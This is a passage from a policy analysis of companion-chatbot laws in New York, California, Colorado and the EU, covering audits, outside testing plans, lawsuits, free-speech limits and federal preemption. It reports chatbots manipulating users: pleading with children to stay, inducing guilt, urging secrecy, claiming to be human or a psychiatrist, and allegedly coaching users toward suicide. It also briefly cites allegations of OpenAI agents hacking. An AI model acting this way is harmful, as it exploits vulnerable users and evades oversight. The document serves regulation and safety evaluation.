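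Neither New York's law nor SB 243 requires the chatbot to end the conversation after a referral, and SB 1119 calls for "timely in-service support" for children. A sensible protocol would have the chatbot leave any role-play, ask whether the user is in immediate danger, offer a one-tap connection to a crisis line and stay available while the user decides. The chatbot would refuse to discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, however long the conversation had lasted.

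Operators could test this approach against a standard referral by randomly assigning users to one or the other and counting how many open the connection. With the users' consent, a crisis service could also record whether they stayed on the line and how they felt afterwards. The annual referral counts that California and Oregon require don't measure these outcomes, because they include every message an operator displayed, whether or not anyone called.

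## How compliance is checked

Anyone who opens an app can see whether it shows an identity notice. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the app detects suicidal users or recognises a 15-year-old who claims to be 21, because most of that evidence is in the company's logs. California's SB 243 relies on operators' own yearly reports. SB 1119 adds risk assessments and independent audits, and Colorado's draft rules list what the state would look for in an investigation.

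### What counts as evidence

| Duty | Evidence of compliance | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | Screen recordings from new accounts | Anyone |
| Reminders | Recordings of sessions longer than the interval | Anyone with a few hours to spare |
| No claims to be human | Answers to many differently worded questions; the operator's instructions to the model | Testers can collect the answers; the operator has the instructions |
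| Limits on emotional replies | Replies to many goodbyes; records of what the operator designed the replies to do | Testers can collect the replies; the operator has the records |
| Crisis detection | Scripted conversations; the detector's error rates; logs of real cases | Testers can run the scripts; the operator has the rest |
| Age checks | Error rates for people of known age; signs of a user's age that the operator ignored | The operator and any outside age-checking company |
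| No memory by default for children | Whether the chatbot recalls earlier chats; what the company stores | Testers can check recall; only the operator knows what it stores |

Ordinary code displays the notice, so it should appear every time on the same version of an app, and a few recordings on each type of device are usually enough to check it. Replies from a language model vary, so testers need many of them to estimate how often the chatbot breaks a rule.

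A less obvious weakness of logs is that a crisis detector's log omits the messages the detector missed. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, the detector didn't flag 988,665 users, 150 of whom showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. An auditor who read the chats of 1,000 unflagged users, chosen at random, would have only about a 14% chance of finding any of the 150. Even an auditor with full access therefore needs scripted tests. Reading conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold would also help.

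### California's switch to self-reporting

According to the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to undergo regular audits by an independent third party and post a summary on their websites. Operators would also have had to report how many interactions included users expressing suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself had raised the subject.

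The amendments of 4 September 2025 replaced the audits with self-reporting, as the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) records. The Tech Oversight Project listed this among its reasons for withdrawing support. Operators must now send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report containing:

- the number of times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
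- their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- their protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions

The reports can't include personal information about users. They begin on 1 July 2027, so the first should cover 2026. The Tech Oversight Project called this delay "unacceptably long".

A referral count is hard to interpret on its own. An app that reports 40 referrals may have few users in distress, or its detector may miss most of them. The earlier version's two numbers, detections and referrals, would have been more useful. If an app had detected 1,000 worrying conversations and made 400 referrals, someone could have asked about the other 600.

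The state's public health department expected to collect and publish the data with its existing staff, which suggests it doesn't plan to verify the figures. It may also struggle to notice missing reports. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists the number of operators in the state as unknown and cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps worldwide.

### SB 1119's assessments and audits

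SB 1119 brings back independent checks, but only for operators that allow children. The dates and recipients below come from the text on GovBuddy.

| Document | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | From 1 July 2027, before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot | The operator keeps it; an auditor can see it if necessary |
| Child safety policy | From 1 July 2027, with updates as needed | The public |
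| Full audit report | First audit by 1 January 2029 or before a later launch, then every two years | The operator; the attorney general on request, for cause |
| Summary of the audit's findings | Within 30 business days of receiving the audit | The attorney general |
| High-level summary | Within 90 days of receiving the report | The public |

The risk assessment must cover physical or financial harm to children, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on their privacy, and unlawful discrimination against them. The operator must describe how it tested for these harms. If it used only public benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run, it must explain why it ran no other tests. All operators must also take reasonable measures against the risks they find.

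A chatbot needs an extra audit before a substantial modification if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. One audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots, which matters for apps with millions of characters.

The auditor determines whether the operator has policies and practices to comply with the law and follows them. The auditor can see the necessary documents and must describe how the operator tested its safeguards, but the law doesn't expressly require the auditor to test the chatbot. An operator with careful paperwork could therefore get a good report for a chatbot that still pleads with children to stay, although a competent auditor would run some test conversations anyway.

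Business groups raised other objections in *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), sent in April. They argued that there weren't enough AI auditors, that audits could expose sensitive business information, and that auditors would have to guess how a hypothetical "reasonable child" would react to a reply. The enacted law keeps the "reasonable child" test for emotional harm. Auditors can reduce the guessing, but not eliminate it, by concentrating on whether the operator's own evaluation was sound.

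### Who may audit

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and a separate law, AB 1405, determines which one applies. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026 and should take effect on 1 January 2027, so the second version should apply. This version omits SB 1119's own rules on auditors' independence and competence. It also omits the requirement that the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury, although SB 1119's official digest still mentions it.

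AB 1405 fills most of this gap. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, which presumably include those under SB 1119. Auditors can't audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from working there for 12 months afterwards.

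The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, the day auditor registration becomes compulsory, so an operator that wants to meet the deadline will probably hire its auditor in 2028. That auditor could be unregistered, in which case SB 1119's detailed independence rules wouldn't apply. The auditor would still have to be an "independent third-party auditor", but the law would do little to define independence. The state could avoid this problem by opening the registry early.

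Outsiders will see less under the enacted law than they would have under an earlier version of SB 1119. That version would have required yearly audits and let the attorney general share the confidential reports with qualified researchers, according to the California Legislature. The enacted law gives the public only a high-level summary, which the operator posts. The operator also prepares the summary for the attorney general, and one of its officers must attest that it is accurate.

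Many dedicated companion apps probably earn less than $500 million a year, so they won't need an audit before 2032. Complaints will be the main outside check on them until then. From July 2027, operators that allow children must accept incident reports from third parties, and the attorney general must open a public complaints channel by 1 January 2028.

### Colorado's factors for "reasonable measures"

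Colorado's draft rules explain what "reasonable measures" are, and Tobey and colleagues found no comparable guidance in the other states. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) list four main factors for judging an operator's measures against simulated emotional dependence and isolation:

- whether it regularly tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors
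- whether the safeguards still worked after updates and new features
- whether it monitored the chatbot effectively and acted on users' reports
- whether it promptly fixed the weaknesses it found

The tests should check, among other things, whether the chatbot claims to be human, asks for secrecy, or keeps a child talking by expressing loneliness or guilt. An operator that never ran such tests would have little evidence that it took reasonable measures, even if its chatbot usually behaved well.

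Colorado's standard for sexual content is stricter. Operators must take "technically feasible measures", and under the draft it matters whether the operator could have substantially changed the chatbot or chosen not to release it. An operator that released the chatbot would therefore struggle to defend itself by showing that no filter worked well enough.

*Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parent advocates consider the terms "reasonable" and "technically feasible" weak. The factors partly address this criticism, because an operator can't just declare its own measures reasonable. But they don't set a threshold, so it's unclear whether the state would accept a chatbot that encourages secrecy in 2% of tests.

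Other parts of the draft are easier to measure. For minors, the notice must stay on the screen throughout the chat, in type at least as large as any other text on the interface. A literal reading would make the notice as big as the app's main heading. An interaction can continue through temporary pauses and across several characters, so six half-hour sessions in one day might count as one interaction and trigger a three-hour reminder.

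For crisis detection, the draft defines an "evidence-based method" as one that researchers have validated and tested for sensitivity and specificity. Its examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions for a person to answer. A detector that only reads messages doesn't ask those questions, so an operator would probably have to compare the detector's results with people's answers. This standard is demanding, but meeting it would produce the error rates missing from California's reports.

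Colorado operators must also report to the attorney general every year. The law lets the attorney general ask for any further figures needed to judge whether safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. These reports could be much more informative than California's if the final rules require detection rates and test results.

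The October revision may have changed some of this wording. At the hearing on 26 October, business groups asked the state to revisit the rules and objected to the short compliance deadline (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted at least twelve months between publication and compliance. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise wouldn't be binding. The department doesn't appear to have published final rules yet, although they are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

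### Supervision in the EU

National market surveillance authorities have to find violations of Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act through complaints and their own checks, because the article doesn't require providers to file reports or commission audits. A 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance, which the Act extends to AI systems, lets the authorities demand documents and obtain products under a cover identity, so an official can open an account like any other user. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Supervision depends on whether each country has done so and given its authority enough staff.

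Most of the checking happens inside companies. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how a start-up that makes training software for industry checked its chatbot against Article 50(1). The company found three signs that users were dealing with an AI: a feature name that resembled a well-known chatbot's, a familiar AI icon, and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes. It decided these were sufficient and wrote up its reasons. The work took about two hours and led to no changes in the product.

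This is good evidence that a basic check takes little time, even for a company with about ten people in development and related jobs. But the company assessed itself, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer. The check also predates the European Commission's guidelines. A check based on those would include asking the chatbot what it is and testing whether a screen reader can read the notice. Checking a companion app with many characters would take longer.

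The same start-up spent about 32 hours setting up a system to log what its AI did. Its developers valued the logs for tracing customers' problems, but they rated formal risk management and technical documentation as high effort and low impact because they saw this work as mainly serving auditors. The workshop had only eight participants, all from one company, so other teams may disagree. If they agree, some of SB 1119's risk assessments will be paperwork that nobody uses to improve the chatbot.

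### Testing from outside

Outsiders mostly use two methods. Scripted walk-throughs, like the Dublin evaluation of five companion apps, record notices, payment prompts and cancellation screens, but they are slow. Automated questioning, which Gausen and colleagues used, gives reliable rates, but only for models, not finished apps. Neither study measured whether an operator had complied with a particular statute.

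Protections for children are harder to test. Nobody verifies the age entered under California's system of age signals, so an adult tester can set up a phone as a 15-year-old's and check whether the app ends the session after an hour. But an adult can't test how often a face scan wrongly classifies 15-year-olds as adults. That requires young volunteers with their parents' consent, or figures from the age-checking company.

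### A test under New York's law

New York's 2025 law is a good candidate for an outside test because it is in force and covers all users, so testers don't have to pose as children. The plan below would check one companion app. The last column gives the highest failure rate that would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding no failures in the test.

| Part | What testers do | Number | Highest plausible failure rate |
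|---|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | Start a chat on a new account, on iPhone, Android or the web | 30 accounts | 10% |
| Reminder | Keep a chat going for three and a quarter hours | 10 sessions | 26% |
| Clear crisis | State suicidal thoughts plainly | 100 chats | 3% |
| Indirect crisis | Hint at them, without using obvious words | 100 chats | 3% |
| Late crisis | State them plainly after half an hour of ordinary talk | 100 chats | 3% |
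| False alarms | Mention death harmlessly, for example in a film plot | 100 chats | 3% |

The test would take about 120 hours of chatting. Clinicians should write the crisis messages, and the team should decide in advance what counts as a referral. Two people should then score each recording separately. Without the harmless chats, an app that showed a hotline number after every message would get a perfect score. Testers should agree on what to do if the operator's staff believe a test message is real and contact the police.

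The results for notices would be fairly easy to interpret, even with only ten sessions. A reminder that runs on a timer should appear every time, so even one missing reminder would justify an investigation.

If the app made a crisis referral in 80 of the 100 indirect chats, its true rate for messages like these would probably be between 71% and 87%. That wouldn't establish a violation, because New York requires only "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts. A court would also want to know what the operator had tried, which only the operator's records can show.

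The test also could not show how many real users in danger the app fails to detect. Their messages don't read like a test script, and someone who has talked to the same character for a year may get different replies from someone with a new account. The results would apply only to the version tested, so the team would have to repeat at least part of the work after a major update.

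## Enforcement, free speech and federal preemption

New York's attorney general enforces the state's companion law, and users can't sue under it when a chatbot omits a required reminder. In California and Oregon, people harmed by a violation can sue. Nobody appears to have brought a case under a companion chatbot statute. States and families have instead relied on older laws against deception, dangerous products and careless conduct.

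### Who can act, and for how much

| Law | Who can act | What they can seek |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | Attorney general only | Up to $15,000 per day |
| California, SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | A court order, legal fees, and $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater |
| Oregon, from 2027 | Individuals | Statutory damages of $1,000 per violation |
| Washington, from 2027 | Attorney general; people injured in their "business or property" | Penalties for the state; actual damages for individuals, which a court may triple up to a limit |
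| EU AI Act | National authorities and, in some cases, the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for a missing notice; up to €35 million or 7% for banned manipulation |

Washington enforces its law through its general Consumer Protection Act, which doesn't give individuals a fixed sum per violation or cover purely emotional injury. A teenager distressed by a clingy character might therefore have no claim, though a parent who paid for the subscription might have one. Orrick nonetheless groups Washington with Oregon as a state where individuals can sue for statutory damages.

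SB 243 lets individuals sue through a private right of action but doesn't name a public enforcer. The state attorney general can probably still act through California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that violate other statutes. SB 1119 expressly authorises lawsuits by certain public prosecutors and by a child who suffers actual harm or the child's parent, according to the official digest published by CalMatters (2026). Earlier versions of the digest mentioned punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, but the final one doesn't.

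If an app left out a required notice for 30 days while 10,000 people used it, New York's maximum penalty would be $450,000, assuming the daily amount applies once to the whole app. In California, $1,000 for each user would come to $10 million.

The California figure assumes that every user suffered an injury, which is unlikely. SB 243, as enacted, requires "injury in fact", and someone who always knew the character was software would struggle to show one. Someone who bought a subscription because he thought Emma was a real woman would have a much better claim. This requirement also makes TechNet's fear of lawsuits over one missed reminder seem exaggerated, although the cost of defending a weak case can still push a small company to settle.

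The EU's AI Act doesn't give individuals a right to damages. But consumer organisations can bring collective actions over violations of the Act, and individuals may have claims under national consumer or data protection law.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida filed what its attorney general describes as the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

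The complaint relies on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Clay Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks the case gives other plaintiffs a model to follow whether Florida wins or loses. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) adds that legislators can also learn from it which chatbot behaviour they might want to prohibit.

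Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT hurt young users and that OpenAI misled the public about the chatbot's safety. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Iowa alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people towards suicide or violence. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

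Some of these allegations closely match the companion laws' limits on secrecy and flattery, but the states' legal claims are that the conduct was deceptive or unfair and that it created a public nuisance.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children, including safeguards against self-harm and explicit content, break reminders, and a rule that users under 18 need a parent's permission. The company said it will keep improving them. It also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures are evidence against the suggestion that most teenagers treat ChatGPT as a companion, but weaker evidence against the claim that it harmed some of them, because an average can hide a small number of very heavy users.

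The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that they also cite hacking by OpenAI's AI agents and want to restrict its work on models that can improve themselves. The cases therefore cover much more than companionship, and companion issues could end up as a small part of a settlement.

Settlements can still change products. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over social media addiction and settling claims by nearly every state. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Industry-wide coverage is one of the better arguments for a statute, since a settlement binds only those who sign it.

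California has its own companion chatbot law, but its suit against OpenAI concerns cybersecurity incidents and the testing of advanced models. The California Attorney General announced the suit on 15 November in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

Attorneys general can also apply pressure without suing. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* describes a 2025 letter to OpenAI that raised concerns about chatbots' inappropriate interactions with children and warned that the company's planned restructuring was "subject to review" to protect its charitable mission. This form of pressure won't work on most companion apps, because few began as charities.

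### Character.AI and the families

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024. Her case produced the best-known ruling on chatbots and free speech but never reached a verdict. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms.

*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) overstates both the number of wrongful-death cases settled and their legal effect. It counts five, but some of the families' claims concerned children who survived. It also treats the settlements as having established legal liability, but a settlement doesn't decide whether a company is liable. The settlements do show that the companies preferred to pay rather than continue the cases, perhaps because of the publicity a trial would bring.

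Two states without companion laws have sued Character Technologies. Kentucky sued that same month under its consumer protection and privacy laws, and Pennsylvania followed in May with its case about the character who claimed to be a psychiatrist.

Private cases against OpenAI have also multiplied. In April 2026 the law firm of Matt Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over a client's severe mental health problems. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the companies of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safeguards. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

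### Italy's fine and the FTC's study

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the US company behind Replika, €5 million in April 2025 under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective age check, even though it claimed to exclude minors. The authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data two years earlier.

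Data protection law is useful for regulating companion apps because almost everything that makes them personal depends on personal data. An authority can act on a missing age check without proving that a conversation hurt anyone. But the GDPR has no rule against a character that makes users feel guilty, so an app could comply and keep that character.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the answers can lead to an enforcement case. Mills also mentions a 67-page complaint to the FTC, which is a request for action, not a finding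 by the agency.

### Why older laws have done the work

The main reason is that Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine all died before any companion law took effect, and most of these laws don't start until 2027. Of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have companion laws that aren't yet in force, and the other five have none.

Consumer law also avoids the question of whether a product is a companion chatbot. A state suing over ChatGPT under SB 243 or a similar law would first have to establish that ChatGPT is one. Under a general law against deception, the product's category hardly matters, and the state can use the company's own statements about safety. A bereaved family would gain little from $1,000 per violation and could seek much larger damages through a wrongful-death claim.

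A California man has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT violated California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The suit is fairly close to the subject of the companion laws, but it doesn't look like a test of California's companion law, SB 243, either, because that law doesn't regulate medical advice.

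The new statutes could have indirect effects before anyone sues under them. SB 243's duties and remedies are "cumulative" with those in other laws, so a family can bring a negligence claim and cite the lack of a crisis protocol as evidence that the operator was careless. New York's attorney general may also have contacted operators privately. The laws may already have had some effect, but because there are no public cases, no court has interpreted their vaguer words.

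### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech or force people to speak. A court has to decide whether a chatbot's replies are speech before applying the amendment to them.

Character Technologies raised this defence in Garcia's case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the claims. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

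Conway left open whether chatbots have free speech rights, though news reports sometimes say she ruled that they have none. Her decision doesn't bind other courts, and the settlement ended the chance of an appeal in that case.

One of operators' two main arguments is that a chatbot's output is their own speech, because people write its instructions, choose its training methods and decide what it may say, much as an editor chooses what to publish. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expressive, though Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether this would still hold if an AI made the choices. The comparison with an editor is weaker for companion chatbots, because nobody at the company chooses individual sentences such as "come home to me".

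The other argument rests on users' right to receive information and ideas, which needn't depend on whether a human composed the words. A reader who learns about contraception from a chatbot learns the same facts as one who reads a leaflet. This argument seems stronger, and a court could accept it without deciding that a machine has rights. Operators would be unwise to rely on Conway's ruling as their opponents do, and legislatures would be equally unwise to assume that the First Amendment doesn't apply.

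### When a state may require a notice

Courts usually treat a law that compels speech with as much suspicion as one that bans it. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

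The identity notice fits this test well because "You are talking to an AI" is a short, true and largely undisputed statement about the operator's own product. SB 243's notice fits best because it applies only where a reasonable person would be misled.

New York's version is a little more vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it also covers people who already know the chatbot isn't human. Its supporters have defended the repeated notice as a way to interrupt attachment, which is a different aim from preventing deception. Several federal appeals courts have accepted other reasons for factual disclosures, such as public health, but the Supreme Court took a narrow view of *Zauderer* in 2018, when it ruled against California's required notices for pregnancy centres. A judge might also want evidence that reminders reduce attachment, and there is no field trial to cite. The notice would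 probably survive anyway, because it imposes little burden and some users are confused.

Warnings about harm are harder to defend. NetChoice, a technology trade association, is challenging social media warning laws in New York and California. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, presents the New York law as forcing websites to carry the state's message. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* describes the same argument in the California case. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

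These cases concern social media, but their reasoning could also apply to chatbots. A company required to say that social media damages mental health must endorse a disputed conclusion, whereas the identity notice states an undisputed fact. SB 243's statement that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" falls somewhere between the two, as does a reminder to take a break, which is fairly mild advice.

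### Why limits on replies face stricter review

A law that forbids particular content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. The state must show that it has a compelling interest, such as protecting children, and that no less restrictive rule would serve that interest.

The closest precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court found that the state's studies showed a correlation between the games and aggression, but not that the games caused it. Much of the evidence on companion chatbots and loneliness is also correlational. The experiments on manipulative replies to users' goodbyes are stronger evidence of causation because the researchers assigned the replies at random, but the participants were adults.

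States have several ways to avoid strict scrutiny:

- Fraud and misleading commercial speech get little or no protection. A ban on claiming to be human is easier to defend when the claim helps to sell a subscription than when it is a line in a vampire story.
- A state can argue that it is regulating a product's conduct. Conway let Garcia's product liability claims proceed as far as they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas in its conversations.
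- Rules on session length or notifications apply whatever the chatbot says, so a court would probably use intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, made a similar distinction in September 2025 in a case about SB 976, the state's social media law. While the case continued, the court left most of the limits on addictive feeds in place but blocked a rule on hiding like counts, which it treated as a restriction on content.

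New York's S9051B is the hardest to defend on free speech grounds, because whether a reply counts as flattery, an opinion or an emotional appeal depends on what it says. The law could also be challenged for vagueness. The strongest defence is that New York restricts a product feature that deceives children about a machine. That argument works for a reply such as "Part of me is really awake" but is much weaker for "I think he treated you badly", which might be sound advice.

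The limits in California's SB 1119 also depend on content, but they are narrower. For example, they cover praise only when it is "excessive", and they protect only children unless an operator chooses not to determine users' ages.

### Age checks after Paxton

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The Court reasoned that states may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so. It concluded that the burden on adults is therefore incidental and that the law needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny.

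This helps a state defend age checks on sexual role-play apps. It offers less support for checks on friendship apps, because minors have a right to most speech that isn't obscene for them. New York's S9051B requires checks for both sexual content and simulated friendship.

Lower courts may extend *Paxton* anyway. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio on a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, criticise the ruling for ignoring evidence that social media's effects are mixed, and say they had warned that *Paxton* wouldn't stay limited to pornography. Their objection about the evidence is reasonable, but the ruling still gives states a useful precedent for laws on companion chatbots.

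In a new case, NetChoice has sued to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which covers addictive feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The case could indirectly affect the state's chatbot law, S9051B, which borrows that Act's rules. If NetChoice won, operators would probably still need an age check under S9051B, but they would have less guidance on what the state accepts.

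### Which duties are most at risk

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have filed a constitutional challenge to a companion chatbot law. That could change quickly, because S9051B and several other laws take effect on 1 January. The ranking below is a judgment based on these precedents and lists the safest duties first.

| Duty | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening identity notice | Low | A short, undisputed fact about the operator's own product |
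| Crisis protocol and referral | Low | A very strong state interest, and operators choose most of the wording |
| No sexually explicit content for minors | Low if limited to material obscene for minors | States already have this power |
| No false claims to be human or licensed | Low to moderate | Fraud has little protection, but fiction has a lot |
| Reports and audits | Moderate | Facts are easy to require; opinions about harm aren't |
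| Reminders and break advice | Moderate | Many users already know, and the benefit is unproven |
| Time limits and notification settings | Moderate | They don't depend on content but restrict access to lawful speech |
| Age checks for non-sexual companions | High | *Paxton* concerned sexual material |
| Limits on warmth, opinions and flattery | High | They depend on content and are hard to define |
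| A ban on all companions for minors, as in the GUARD Act | Highest | It removes lawful conversations along with harmful ones |

The rating for reports reflects *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A count of crisis referrals is much more factual than those reports. SB 1119's risk assessments require more judgment than a count does, though mostly about the operator's own product.

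The ranking doesn't measure how useful the duties are. Limits on guilt-inducing goodbyes have better experimental support than reminders but more legal risk, because they restrict what the chatbot says. A legislature could reduce the risk by limiting such a rule to replies that obstruct someone trying to leave or cancel, since that obstruction looks more like an unfair sales practice.

SB 243 has a severability clause, which keeps the remaining provisions in force if a court strikes one down. The crisis protocol could therefore remain in force even if a court struck down the warning about minors.

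### The executive order on state AI laws

Federal law can also override state law, which is called preemption. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for one national AI policy in place of differing state laws. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considers onerous. It also threatened some states' broadband funding.

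The order doesn't cancel any state law. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can preempt a state law, and only a court can strike one down. State officials can therefore keep enforcing their companion laws unless a judge stops them.

The order exempts child safety laws only in its section on legislation, a limit that summaries often leave out. In that section, the president asked advisers to draft a federal framework that would override conflicting state laws but not otherwise lawful child safety protections. The instructions to the task force contain no such exemption, so it could still sue over the companion laws. Those laws are unlikely first targets, because suing over a law that protects children would fit badly with the order's own policy.

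Rules that cover adults, such as New York's notice for every user and Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human, are more exposed to a challenge from the task force because they aren't only child safety rules. The task force would still need a legal theory. It could argue that a state is unlawfully burdening interstate commerce, but that argument is difficult when the state applies the same rule to local and out-of-state companies, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that affected farms across the country.

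An older federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, may offer operators a better defence in some cases. It protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided and overrides inconsistent state law. A chatbot's reply probably isn't someone else's information, because the operator's system produced it. The defence is stronger when a user wrote the character, as on Character.AI, although the model still generates each answer. The defence wouldn't cover an operator's failure to display its own notice.

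### Bills in Congress

Congress hasn't passed a law overriding the companion statutes. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the preemption covers laws on AI *development*.

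That word could determine whether the draft preempts the companion laws. An identity notice concerns how an operator offers a finished chatbot, so a state could argue that the draft doesn't cover it. SB 1119's requirement to assess risks before release is harder to separate from development, especially when the operator also builds the model.

A Senate draft from September goes further in some ways. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, wouldn't necessarily substitute for a specific rule such as an hourly reminder.

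Federal child safety bills also raise the issue of preemption. The House's KIDS Act would require a notice every three hours. Washington State could keep its hourly reminders for minors if the final law set a minimum and let states go further. But if the law set a single national rule, states might be unable to require notices more often than every three hours. A bill that is stricter than current federal law could therefore weaken protection in some states.

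Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of AI bills across both chambers. The Democrats' gains in the November midterms have changed these bills' prospects, but their fate is still uncertain. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but does not rule out a federal standard. An operator that delays its preparations for January in the hope that Congress will preempt state laws takes a considerable risk.
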